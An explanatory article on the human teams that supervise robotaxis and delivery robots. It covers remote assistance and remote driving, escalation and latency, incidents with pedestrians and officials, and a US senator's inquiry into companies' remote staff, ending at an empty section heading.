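# Human supervision teams between autonomous machines and the public: when they step in, how complaints are judged, and who answers for failures

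## What does a human supervision team do between a machine and the public?

Robotaxis, delivery robots, customer-service chatbots and similar machines deal with the public without a worker beside them, but most have a human supervision team. This team is the people, remote or on site, whom an operator (the company running the service) employs to watch, help or stop its machines and to deal with anyone the machines affect. They settle questions that the software cannot, talk to riders, passers-by and the police, and handle complaints. The fullest records concern robotaxis, but a delivery robot on a sidewalk is a simpler example of the job, because most people who meet one have no dealings with the company.

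On 21 October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue when she saw a robot sitting in the curb cut on the far side, the small ramp between street and sidewalk. She expected it to move before she got there, but it did not. The walk signal was about to end, so she drove her chair up the sloping edge of the ramp, where it could easily have got stuck. *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021), a study she co-wrote, describes the incident.

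The robot belonged to Starship Technologies, which was testing about 25 robots near the campus. Ackerman described the encounter on Twitter. Less than two hours later the university announced a pause in testing, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019), and Starship replied that it was looking into the matter urgently. The City of Pittsburgh also contacted the company about access to ramps, as Food Logistics' *Food Delivery Robots Pulled From College Campus After Concerns of Mobility* notes. Starship first apologised, then reviewed the robot's camera footage and issued a new statement without an apology. The Pitt News' *Food robot testing has resumed* quotes Starship's spokesman, who was glad to see that Ackerman had travelled "past the robot without stopping". The company still changed its map of the intersection to leave more room,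 and the robots were back after four days.

The footage and Ackerman's account hardly conflict. Starship held the recording, which showed that she got past the robot. She never denied that. She complained that the robot had left her in a roadway with the signal about to change.

### Three routes through the team

Requests for help go from the machine to the team. Sidewalk robots report their status to a remote operations centre, where a worker can take over one that is stuck or confused (Rojas, 2026, *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*). These requests depend on the software registering a problem. A robot waiting at a crossing for a gap in the traffic may have nothing to report, even if there is a wheelchair in front of it.

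The team takes calls from the public, talks with people over the intercom and receives complaints. Serve Robotics, which runs delivery robots in Los Angeles and elsewhere, puts a customer service number on each machine in raised lettering and braille. On its page *Our commitments to accessibility*, the company promises staff who speak several languages during operating hours. But Bennett and colleagues found that people had so little success reaching shared scooter and bicycle companies that some American cities began taking the reports through 311, their non-emergency line.

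The team also sends instructions to riders, issues apologies and calls the emergency services. In late summer 2026, a woman out running filmed several robots belonging to Coco, another delivery company, bunched up on a Chicago sidewalk. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that Coco apologised for the inconvenience and said a deployment error had made several robots reroute at once as they left their station.

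Both of these encounters became known because someone posted about them, so we can learn little from them about how teams treat people who phone in without posting. Posting also drew abuse. Ackerman read so many vile comments that she felt unsafe on her campus. Mark Chaney, a disability advocate who filmed his collision with a Serve robot in West Hollywood in September 2025, received death threats, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025).

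### Assisting, driving, watching, tending and answering complaints

SAE International, an engineering standards body, supplies much of the vocabulary for remote work in its standard J3016. It defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of "information or advice" by a remote person to a driverless vehicle, to help it continue its trip when its automated driving system "encounters a situation it cannot manage" (quoted in Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*). The vehicle keeps control of its own movement. Remote driving means doing part or all of the driving, including steering, braking and accelerating, in real time from somewhere else. For example, a remote assistant might tell a robotaxi that the object ahead is an empty bag, whereas a remote driver would steer the vehicle round it.

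Some commands, such as ordering a safe stop, releasing a waiting vehicle or sounding its horn, fall between advising and driving, and some researchers call this "remote intervention". Continuous monitoring means watching the incoming data whether or not the machine has sent a request. These terms are not used consistently. Shi and colleagues point out that "remote management" includes remote driving in one United Nations working document but excludes it in a research review. An operator's assurance that its staff only "assist" therefore conveys little unless the operator also says which commands they can send.

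Other work happens beside the machine or after an incident. A robot wrangler sets up, tends, protects and troubleshoots a deployed robot, usually within reach of it. A complaint handler receives reports that a machine did harm, broke a rule or got in the way, then looks for evidence and replies. The handler may reply days later and may never have seen the machine.

In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, sorts the human work into six roles by what the person has to do. Each role has an on-site and a remote version.

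| Role | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Keeps continuous control of at least one part of the machine's motion | Steers a vehicle over a data link |
| Supervisor | Watches, notices trouble unprompted and intervenes | Presses a remote stop button |
| Decider | Answers a specific question that the machine sends | Says whether a traffic light is red |
| Responder | Deals with an incident that has no set script | Plans a way out for a stuck vehicle, or talks to the police |
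| Standby worker | Stays alert and ready to take up another role | Waits in a call-centre pool |
| Maintainer | Keeps the machine fit for service | Charges, repairs or diagnoses it |

Koopman uses "operator" to mean an individual at the controls, not the company. His list responds to a dispute in the robotaxi industry over whether remote workers are "drivers" or only "assistants". He says the companies hold that assistants have no responsibility for safety, and that they cite an industry best-practice document which states that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions. Koopman replies that reading a traffic signal or identifying an object is itself part of driving. He also argues that if the worker's answer changes what the vehicle does, the worker has contributed to the result, and if it changes nothing, there was no point in asking.

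This argument about causes is hard to refute, but it does not settle how much blame belongs to a worker who had a poor picture and little time. Koopman himself objects to scapegoating someone whom the company put in an unworkable job. The responder on his list deals with a crash scene or a stranded passenger, but none of the six roles covers the person who reads Ackerman's complaint the next morning and decides what the company will say.

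How to interpret an accident can depend on the role a worker was playing. Two robots crashed at bus shelters two days apart in March, and the crashes would have looked much alike to a passer-by. Serve's chief executive said that three internal sensors had failed at once in his company's crash. Coco blamed the other partly on poor light and partly on a remote worker's decision to take the robot round a post and through the shelter, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*.

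### Stopping, escalation and delay

A machine that cannot go on usually stops. For automated vehicles, J3016 calls the result a minimal risk condition, a "stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, stress that such a stop is not necessarily safe. Some of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. Given their assumptions about braking and reaction times, they judged the manoeuvre unsafe.

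The standard covers road vehicles, but the same difficulty arises on sidewalks. Serve said that in Chaney's collision, a system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way had instead put the robot in his path. By Serve's account, the robot then sensed a person nearby and came to a full stop, which the company considers its fail-safe state, and Chaney ran into it while accelerating to get around it. Chaney's account in ABC7's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025) ends differently, with the robot backing into him after he hit it. In both accounts, the stop was part of the accident. A definition based on crashes also leaves out Ackerman's case, in which a stationary robot put a person in danger without touching them.

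Stopping the machine gives time for escalation, which means passing a case from the machine to a person, or from one person to another with more authority or skill. The handoff is the moment when a person takes over a task or conversation. Latency is the delay between an event at the machine and its appearance to the remote worker, or between the worker's reply and its arrival. The person in the street must also wait for a worker to become free and then to understand the scene.

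Brettin and colleagues describe a case in which these delays matter. An automated vehicle reaches a construction site it cannot handle and calls a remote worker, who guides it through and then hands back control. If the connection degrades halfway, the worker can no longer control the vehicle properly, and the vehicle is outside the conditions its own driving system was designed for. It might hit someone, or brake hard in front of a following car. They would therefore allow remote operation only where the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition by itself. The remote worker then helps the vehicle continue its trip, but safety does not depend on that help.

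### Users, bystanders and officials

Users, such as a robotaxi rider or a customer waiting for a meal, have chosen to use the machine. They normally have an account with the company and have a claim to both the service and their safety while using it. Companies have an obvious commercial reason to respond to them.

A bystander has made no such choice. In a story carried by MyJoyOnline, Chicago resident John Roberts says he thought delivery robots were "kind of neat" until he and his family had to dodge one on a path reserved for walking. Bystanders are entitled to safe passage, but they may not know whose machine is in the way. Sometimes they do the supervision team's work. Rojas cites research on online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck delivery robot. People post the striking encounters, so we can't tell from that count how often this happens.

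Officials with public authority include first responders, such as police officers, firefighters and ambulance workers, and the people who run streets or issue permits. Within days of Chaney's collision, someone filmed a Serve robot blocking a fire truck in Hollywood. A fire crew needs the robot moved within seconds, whereas the Pittsburgh officials who asked about ramps needed the company to change how it ran its robots. A customer service line is too slow for a fire crew, and it is not much help to a wheelchair user in the road either.

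### From supervisory control to street fleets

Decades ago, engineers developed the idea of a person overseeing a partly independent machine for places that people could not easily reach, such as the moon and the sea floor. Thomas Sheridan, whose work shaped the field, called this human supervisory control. One or more people are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" (quoted in *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan 2017), while the computer itself runs the control loop that acts on the world. The human sets goals, watches and corrects. Engineers did not have to include the public in the theory, because there were no bystanders in those places.

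Food delivery robots appeared on Los Angeles sidewalks in late 2018. Rojas reports that by December 2026 Serve was running more than 2,000 robots, and in Seoul one worker at the delivery service Baemin could supervise more than 20, up from two or three at the start. Baemin's robots cover 99.2 percent of their distance without human intervention, but this figure doesn't reflect how long a robot spends stopped, such as when it blocks a ramp.

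Rahwan gives the human in such a system two functions, which are to spot and correct misbehaviour and to answer for harm. He thinks this works where everyone wants the same thing, as passengers and pilot both want the aircraft to land safely. It works less well where interests compete. For example, a worker deciding whether to back a delivery robot out of a curb cut must choose between letting a stranger pass and delivering a paying customer's dinner on time.

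### A mediator on the operator's payroll

People sometimes describe supervision teams as mediators between machine and public, which can mean several roles. The team acts as an interpreter when it explains to a person what the machine is doing and conveys to the machine what the person wants. It acts as a gatekeeper when it decides which reports go further and who sees the recordings. It also represents the operator, speaking for the company when it apologises or declines to. In Pittsburgh, Starship did all of this when it explained where its robots were supposed to wait, reviewed its own video, and withdrew its apology. When testing resumed, the public was to send feedback directly to Starship, according to Martines in *food delivery robots return to pitt campus friday*.

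A supervision team has a stake in the disputes it handles, whereas a mediator in a legal dispute is supposed to have none. The team's employer pays it, writes its procedures, holds the logs and may have to pay if the team admits fault. Serve Robotics says that after a complaint it reviews its logs, sensor or video data and the accounts of the people involved. This is a sensible procedure, but the company is reviewing a complaint against itself.

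The staff can still be honest. Coco volunteered that its own remote worker's judgement had contributed to a crash, and Starship altered its map even while disputing the complaint. But they work for the company, so a person with a grievance needs somewhere else to go when they say no. Chaney asked Serve to set up an accessibility council, which would include disabled people in the discussion but would still belong to the company. A Los Angeles official told Bennett and colleagues that the 311 line gave the city a paper trail, which it could use to hold companies to a deadline for responding.

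## Who staffs these teams, and what may they do?

On 3 February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies that run automated vehicles in the United States. He asked who their remote workers were and what the companies let them do. His 14 questions covered how often these workers intervene, where they work, what qualifications they hold, how long signals take to travel and how the companies protect the connection. His staff sent follow-up questions, and on 31 March he published the companies' letters and his findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

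The seven companies were Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which work mainly on passenger vehicles. Markey's findings rest on what the companies chose to tell him in their letters, which they knew he might publish. The letters are therefore good evidence of what the companies allow and require their staff to do, but much weaker evidence of how well the staff do it.

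None of the seven companies would disclose how often its staff intervene. Aurora (2026) replied only that the frequency varies, May Mobility and Waymo called the figure confidential, and Tesla skipped the question. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote sessions in 2022 and account for about 6 percent now. Without the totals, we can't tell whether its vehicles need less help or just a different kind.

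Markey's office argues that the frequency of requests would show how autonomous the vehicles are. Waymo disputes this, saying that its software often requests more context when it could carry on without it, and resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. If so, a raw count of requests would exaggerate how much the cars depend on people. Waymo could avoid this by publishing the number of answers its software used. It already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing.

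### What remote staff may do

Six of the companies describe much the same arrangement, in which staff advise and the vehicle's software drives. In Motional's example, a vehicle meets unusual traffic controls in a pickup area, stops, and sends a remote agent a description of the scene with a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as changing lanes twice to get past a blockage. The software then checks the surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it detects a clear path. If nothing works, Motional can send someone to the vehicle. Waymo's vehicles often send the request as a multiple-choice question, according to a company statement in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention*.

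Tesla gives its staff more power. They can unlock the doors, restart the vehicle's systems, change its destination and nudge it forwards or back. When everything else has failed, they may also drive it. According to Tesla's letter, they may take over only when the car is stopped or barely moving, and may drive it no faster than 10 mph. Tesla allows this so that remote workers can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

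Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 mph travels more than four feet in that time. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies to say its staff may take direct control, gave Markey no latency figure, but says it checks the quality of the connection before the car accepts any command.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent could prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of traffic. The tool is closest to remote intervention, and Waymo says nobody has used it outside training.

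| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give trucks information and advice | Texas and Pennsylvania | No figure |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | Michigan | 100 to 140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another | Nevada | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
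| Tesla | Advise, send set commands, and drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Texas and California | No figure |
| Waymo | Advise; some US staff have the 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median 150 ms from US sites, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess a scene or suggest a path | United States | Worst case 333 ms |

### Waymo's team

Waymo gave the fullest account of its staff. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines, where outside contractors handle oversight under Waymo's direct supervision. These figures are probably out of date, because they come from February, when Waymo served six American cities. By August it was sending cars to 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster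 than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

Agents have to pass a test for each type of request before they handle it live. For some requests, the agent only checks whether the cabin is empty or clean, while for harder ones the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. Waymo's system sends a request only to an agent with the right certificate. The agent then returns to a common pool and may next help a different car. An agent who makes a mistake loses the certificate at once and has to retrain.

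The most senior agents form the Event Response Team, which works only in the United States. They respond to crashes, talk to riders and the police, arrange towing and collect data for regulators. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team could move a stopped vehicle. In one such case, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 after a Waymo car hit a student on foot in Santa Monica, and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until the police came. The student reported minor injuries.

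The Philippine sites became a political issue the day after Markey sent his letter. At a Senate hearing, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed under questioning from Markey that some of the remote staff worked in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In its defence, Waymo mainly argues that avoiding a collision never depends on an agent's reaction time, because agents don't steer or watch cars continuously. It adds that sites on two continents help it run day and night, and that if one centre goes down, the others take over.

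Waymo also cites a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a certification company, which spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance sites. Waymo says the auditors confirmed that its practices follow the industry's best-practice document for remote assistance. This is more outside scrutiny than the other six reported. But the document comes from an industry consortium, and Aurora says it "led the charge" in creating the definitions. Such an audit can show that Waymo trains its agents as the industry thinks it should, but the public can't learn from it how often those agents give a wrong answer.

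### What location, licences and latency show

Markey's office objects to the overseas sites because greater distance raises the risk of delays and dropped connections, and because foreign law may govern the data. It also objects that about half of Waymo's agents hold no US driver's licence, since Waymo requires its Philippine staff to hold only a local one.

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, according to the NTSB. This error shows that basing agents in the United States doesn't prevent all mistakes, but a single case can't show that American and Philippine staff are equally good. Comparing the two groups would require error rates for the same types of request at each site. Waymo should be able to calculate these rates because it scores its agents on correctness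 and handling time, but it has not published them.

The argument for requiring a US licence is that it proves a minimum knowledge of American traffic rules. That knowledge matters when an agent has to read a school bus's signals, but hardly at all when the agent is checking a seat for litter. Waymo says it trains its Philippine agents in local road rules and requires clean driving records. A licence also tests skills that a remote adviser doesn't need. Motional told Markey's staff that a few of its agents have no licence because a physical disability prevents them from getting one, and the job as Motional describes it doesn't require them to be able to drive. A test on the rules of the cities an agent serves would fit the work better than a licence, since an agent in Michigan may be helping a car in Texas.

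Latency is the easiest of the three to measure. Markey asked the companies how long it takes for a person to begin dealing with a vehicle's request. Their figures mostly cover the time data takes to travel, not the wait for a free agent or the time the agent needs to understand the scene. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If it takes three seconds, using an agent in the Philippines adds about a fifth of a second. Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established how much latency makes remote assistance dangerous, and the 300-millisecond figure it cites applies to remote driving.

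The slowest connections matter because an agent working from an old picture may give advice that was right half a second earlier. Markey asked for worst cases as well as averages, but Waymo replied with medians, which don't show how slow the slower half gets. May Mobility's typical delay is among the shortest of the seven companies, but its worst case is at least three times as long. The companies say their software would reject outdated advice, and it may well do so if a cyclist has just ridden into the path. It is harder for the software to reject wrong advice about a situation it could not resolve on its own.

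Working hours probably also affect the quality of answers, although none of Markey's five main findings covers them. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, day or night. May Mobility's work less than eight hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and leave their phones out of reach. Rogers (2026) reports in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* that a revised bill in Washington, DC, would let the city's regulator limit remote operators' hours.

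### Constant watching and help on request

Delivery robot companies differ in how closely they monitor their robots. In Chicago, a person always monitors each of Coco's robots remotely, while Serve's mostly drive themselves and staff step in when necessary, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026). In Koopman's terms, Coco employs supervisors. Serve's model is closer to Waymo's, so more depends on the software detecting when staff are needed.

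Constant watching should catch things that a robot's software misses, such as a wheelchair user waiting to use a blocked ramp. But it's unclear from "always monitored" how many robots each person is watching or how closely. A watcher can also make a poor decision, which Coco partly blamed for its bus shelter crash.

Serve also has local staff in Chicago, where it sends out about 75 robots a day from a hub on the west side. Its local fleet manager, Alex Nelson, talks to the press and to residents who dislike the robots. He told WBEZ Chicago that he is "never going to stop hearing what those people have to say". He also asked whether people who want no robots would accept a car or truck bringing a burrito instead.

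A robot company can also hire another firm to supervise its machines. In 2019, the Singapore company Cognicept supervised mobile robots in warehouses and hotels for other firms, as its chief executive, Michael Sayre, described in *Human in the loop key to unstructured operations, says Cognicept* (Demaitre, 2019). Junior operators in Bangalore took most of the calls. When a robot lost track of its position, a common fault, the operator matched its sensor readings to a map. Harder cases went to a line manager with more technical training, who oversaw five operators. If nobody could solve the problem remotely, Cognicept contacted someone on site, such as a warehouse foreman or a hotel's front desk.

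Sometimes the last step, calling the hotel, was the only useful one. When a drunken wedding guest dragged a hotel robot down a corridor, the remote staff saw the picture swing back and forth and had to call the hotel. Escalation worked there because hotel staff were nearby and could go and look. A robot on a public sidewalk has no such staff nearby, so its operator must employ someone to go out to it or rely on passers-by.

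Cognicept's 2019 arrangement is weak evidence of how teams are staffed today, but Waymo divides the work in a similar way, giving simple requests to less senior agents and reserving crashes for its most experienced ones. At Cognicept, a case moved up when a junior operator couldn't solve it, whereas Waymo's system matches each request to a qualified agent from the start. If the software classifies the request correctly, less experienced agents don't have to recognise that a problem is too hard for them.

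### Workers beside the machine

Waymo points out that remote agents are only a small part of the staff behind its cars. Many of the others work in depots. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a depot worker who had found human faeces, and worse, on back seats. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026), a French summary of the interview, lists updating the cars' software, cleaning them and retrieving them as part of the work.

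For other robots, researchers often call such people wranglers. In *Designing for Robot Wranglers*, Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues (2026) examined what the word covers. They narrowed 1,467 results from four research databases and Google Scholar to 36 papers that described wrangling in any detail. An early wrangler held a rope tied to a walking robot so that it wouldn't damage itself. Later papers use the word for a wide range of jobs.

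Twelve of the papers mention keeping people or the robot safe, and 11 mention routine maintenance, such as charging and resetting. Eight mention correcting what a robot is doing as it does it, and eight mention controlling it directly. Some wranglers also explain the robot to the public or tidy up after it. The wrangler works beside the robot in 23 papers and at a distance in five. Only four papers mention troubleshooting, which is finding and fixing the cause of a fault. Porfirio and colleagues, several of whom have done the job, suspect that researchers troubleshoot far more than they report.

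These counts show how researchers use the word "wrangler" but don't measure how wranglers spend their day. The search also missed people with other titles, such as "robot handler", and the review doesn't cover automated vehicles. To fill some of the gaps, Porfirio and colleagues added accounts of their own experience, which show how a wrangler chooses between getting a robot going again and finding out what went wrong.

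In 2019 one wrangler ran two small humanoid robots at the front desk of a university building, where they answered questions about parking and directions. After a few weeks, a rare fault began to make a robot freeze mid-conversation and keep waving its arms until someone reset it. One day nobody was there, and the wrangler came back after several hours to find the robot's joints overheating. The wrangler let them cool, restarted the robot and put it back to work, because another failure would only lose some data. Finding and fixing the cause took several more days of reading sensor logs.

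The same person prepared very differently for a live fundraising event, where a robot had to roll onto a stage about a metre high. The team spent roughly ten hours on rehearsals, coordination and a safeguard to stop the robot falling into the crowd, for four and a half minutes of remote control. Porfirio and colleagues conclude that wranglers plan ahead when failure would have serious consequences and improvise when it wouldn't. That is sensible, but how serious a failure seems depends on whom the wrangler considers. If a delivery robot blocks a ramp and moves on after a reset, the operator has lost a few minutes, while a wheelchair user may have had to go into the road.

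In a Japanese hat shop, a local worker and a remote expert shared the job of supervising a robot. The local worker, who had no robotics background, handled safety, stopping the robot if a child ran at it, and used a manual to fix common faults. When the manual didn't cover a fault, the expert gave the worker a temporary fix and then searched the logs for the cause. The temporary fix let the shop stay open and gave the expert time to investigate.

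Not everyone who does this work was hired for it. Security guards at the Hirshhorn museum in Washington ended up watching over a humanoid robot because visitors kept handling it, and its hands eventually broke. Management can override a wrangler's decision. Porfirio and colleagues imagine a hospital where a robot that delivers medicine can't understand a busy nurse. The engineer responsible chooses a thorough repair that needs weeks of testing, but the nurses complain to the administrators, who change the delivery schedule instead. The nurses, who had got used to the old schedule, are unhappy with the new one.

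## When does a human step in?

A supervision team can act only once it learns of a problem. With street machines, there are four main ways it learns of one: the machine's software sends a request for help, a worker watching the machine notices trouble, a member of the public calls, or an official gives an order. Chatbots have other triggers, such as a customer asking to speak to a person. In each case, a different person or program decides that help is needed, based on a different view of the scene.

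### The machine asks

Most of the help that robotaxis get starts with a request from their software, before any person knows there is a problem. The simplest way to trigger a request is a fixed threshold. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploring robot that sends an alert if it moves less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or covers no new ground for 10 seconds. Engineers can easily understand and test a rule like this, but it doesn't account for circumstances. It would raise a false alarm when a delivery robot properly waits for a gap in the traffic, and it would miss a robot rolling steadily into wet concrete.

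Companies differ on when a vehicle should request human help. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl first. Waymo's cars may request help even when the software could confidently continue, and they keep making driving decisions while they wait. Aurora's trucks are supposed to make a safe manoeuvre on their own, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds. Waymo says that a collision alert reaches an agent in about 100 milliseconds so that the agent can confirm the crash, and that the car is designed to pull over with or without confirmation.

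The software has the most detailed measurements of the scene, and only it has access to the machine's next planned action. But it doesn't request help with problems it fails to detect, such as a flooded road that it classifies with high confidence as merely wet.

### A watching worker notices

A worker watching the machine can catch some of these mistakes, because the worker decides when to step in. The worker has less information than the software, usually some video and a status display, but can recognise things nobody programmed the software to look for.

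Companies mean different things by "monitoring". Zoox told Markey that its staff monitor its robotaxis, but also that they are not "in the loop" until the software sends a request. Tesla's staff watch a queue of requests and cannot connect to a car whenever they like. If a Tesla makes a mistake and neither the car nor its rider requests help, the remote staff are unlikely to notice.

The other weakness is that supervisors have limited attention. Jiang and colleagues asked 20 people to supervise a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they also checked photographs of objects it had found. In one session there were no alerts, so they had to notice trouble themselves. The robot covered an average of 569 square metres in that session, and people rated their workload at 52 out of 100. In the session with the best alerts, it covered 678 square metres and they rated their workload at 39. They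 said alerts helped most while they were busy with the photographs.

The participants mostly looked for a robot that had stopped, slowed down or returned to an area it had already covered. Software can detect all three. A human watcher is more useful for judging what is happening around the machine, and this experiment did not test that.

### A member of the public calls

A caller can report a problem, but a worker decides whether to act on it. The caller can see the machine from outside and may know something that no camera shows, for example that the doorway it is blocking is a clinic's only step-free entrance. The worker can see the machine's location and its current task.

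Responding to a call goes wrong if the caller can't say which machine it is, or if the worker trusts the screen more than the caller. It also takes longer than answering a request from the software. Waymo's software can send a worker a multiple-choice question, but a caller may be upset and may not know what information the worker needs.

Riders can usually reach the company more easily than bystanders can. Tesla's staff can talk with a rider over a two-way audio link. Motional's remote agents cannot access the cameras or microphones inside the car. This protects riders' privacy, but it means the agents learn about a sick passenger only if someone tells them.

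### An official gives an order

A police officer or firefighter can overrule traffic lights and road signs, and usually understands the emergency better than anyone at the company. But either the machine must recognise their order or a worker must carry it out.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reviews public reports of automated vehicles mishandling encounters with officers. In San Francisco in 2022, police pulled over a car that was driving at night without headlights. When the officer walked away, the car moved forward, then stopped again with its hazard lights on. In another case, a car drove away from officers during a stop. Tandon and colleagues explain that human drivers understand uniforms, gestures and eye contact, while driving software learns mainly from ordinary traffic, where such scenes are rare. If the car does not respond, the officer has to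 contact the company's remote staff or move the car by hand, and either takes time away from the emergency.

Public bodies also make requests about whole fleets. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that in January 2026 the school district in Austin, Texas, again asked Waymo to stop operating on school mornings and afternoons because its cars were passing stopped school buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman says that Waymo refused and asks whether people outside the company should have a part in such decisions.

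The district had only made a request, so the decision stayed with Waymo. The decision was also too big for a remote agent, who answers questions about one car at a time. The district had footage from its bus cameras and Waymo had its cars' records, and each needed the other's evidence to judge the risk well.

### When asking is worth the wait

People make mistakes too, and waiting for them has a cost. A simple rule compares the two. The machine should ask when

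(human error rate × harm) + cost of waiting < machine error rate × harm

The left side is the expected harm from asking, and the right side is the expected harm from carrying on alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mistake would do 1,000 units of harm. The machine would be wrong 2 percent of the time, so the expected harm from carrying on is 20. A person would be wrong 0.5 percent of the time, which gives an expected harm of 5, and waiting for the answer would add another 8. The total for asking is 13, so the machine should ask. If waiting added 30, perhaps because several other machines were already in the queue, the total would be 35 and the machine should not ask.

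The machine can also give up on the trip for now and stop somewhere safe. Suppose this carries a penalty of 18, because a passenger is late and someone has to fetch the car. The next table adds this option and a case in which the car would be blocking a fire station's exit. All the numbers are invented.

| Option | Quick answer | Slow answer | Blocking a fire station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 20 | 20 | 20 |
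| Ask and wait | 13 | 35 | 205 |
| Stop and give up the trip | 18 | 18 | 200 |

The car should request help from a human supervisor if the answer will come quickly, and otherwise stop. In front of a fire station, it should keep moving, even with a 2 percent chance of making a mistake.

The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to find because the error rates must be specific to the kind of case in question. A car that misreads 2 percent of all traffic signals may misread 20 percent of those half hidden by a tree, and people may do badly on those too. An operator that used overall averages would have its cars ask for human help too rarely in hard cases.

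The result also depends on whose interests the operator considers. While the Starship robot waited in the curb cut on Forbes Avenue, the delay did the company almost no harm, but it left Ackerman in the road. A rule based only on the company's interests would have kept the robot where it was.

### When stopping is dangerous

Tandon and colleagues collected cases in which autonomous cars caused problems by stopping, which engineers often treat as the safe choice because a stationary car is unlikely to run into anything. After a shooting in Austin in 2026 that killed three people and put 14 in hospital, a robotaxi reportedly stalled in the road and blocked an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered it out of the way. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several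 cars pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

These cases come from news stories, hearings and complaints by cities, so they include only stops that went wrong. We can't use them to estimate how often stopping is a mistake or how many crashes it prevents, but they show that where a car stops matters as much as whether it stops. Brettin and colleagues add that a car can't minimise risk simply by braking, because it also has to examine its surroundings.

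A car may also be bad at finding a safe place to stop when it needs one. Every company that told Senator Edward J. Markey what happens when a car loses its connection said the car would get itself to a safe state. His office points out that this assumes the car can get off the road without guidance. A car that asked for help because it couldn't make sense of a construction site may also be unable to tell where in the site it is safe to stop.

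The right choice can also change within minutes. When a Waymo car hit the student in Santa Monica, it stopped in its traffic lane almost immediately, according to the NTSB. Stopping there is sensible just after a collision, since someone may be lying near the wheels. Later the car was an obstacle, and the remote agent directed it to the curb. A system that only checks whether the car has stopped would leave it there.

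### Choosing between advice and remote driving

The kind of remote help a company uses affects how often its machines have to stop. In *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, Hans and Walter (2025) compared these two kinds of help for an automated truck that travels between depots, mostly by highway. They divided the truck's surroundings into layers, such as the road, signs and signals, temporary changes, and other traffic, and asked which kind of help would suit each problem.

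They think remote driving is better than remote assistance for roadworks. A remote driver can take over before the truck gets there, drive it through and hand control back on the other side. With remote assistance, the truck has to stop before the assistant can say which sign to obey or suggest a path. Remote driving is also better for a long stretch without lane markings, because an assistant can only help with one spot at a time. At a toll or weigh station, the steps are predictable and the difficulty is usually understanding the staff, so remote assistance is normally enough.

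Remote driving needs a strong, steady connection the whole time. Where coverage is patchy, it would work only in separate areas with good signal. Remote assistance, where a human only advises the vehicle, needs much less from the network. Hans and Walter suspect that robotaxi companies chose it largely because it was easier to add to the software they already had.

Their comparison is an argument about one type of truck, and they didn't test it in an experiment. Hans also works for Vay, which sells remote driving. The claim that a vehicle must stop before it can get advice is probably too strong for robotaxis, since Waymo's cars can request advice while driving. The claim fits better when the software has no acceptable way forward.

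A remotely driven vehicle still needs to be able to stop safely. In a construction-site example from Brettin and colleagues, a remote driver could take a truck through roadworks so that it doesn't have to stop before them, but if the signal were lost, the truck could stop in the middle of them.

### Learning when to ask

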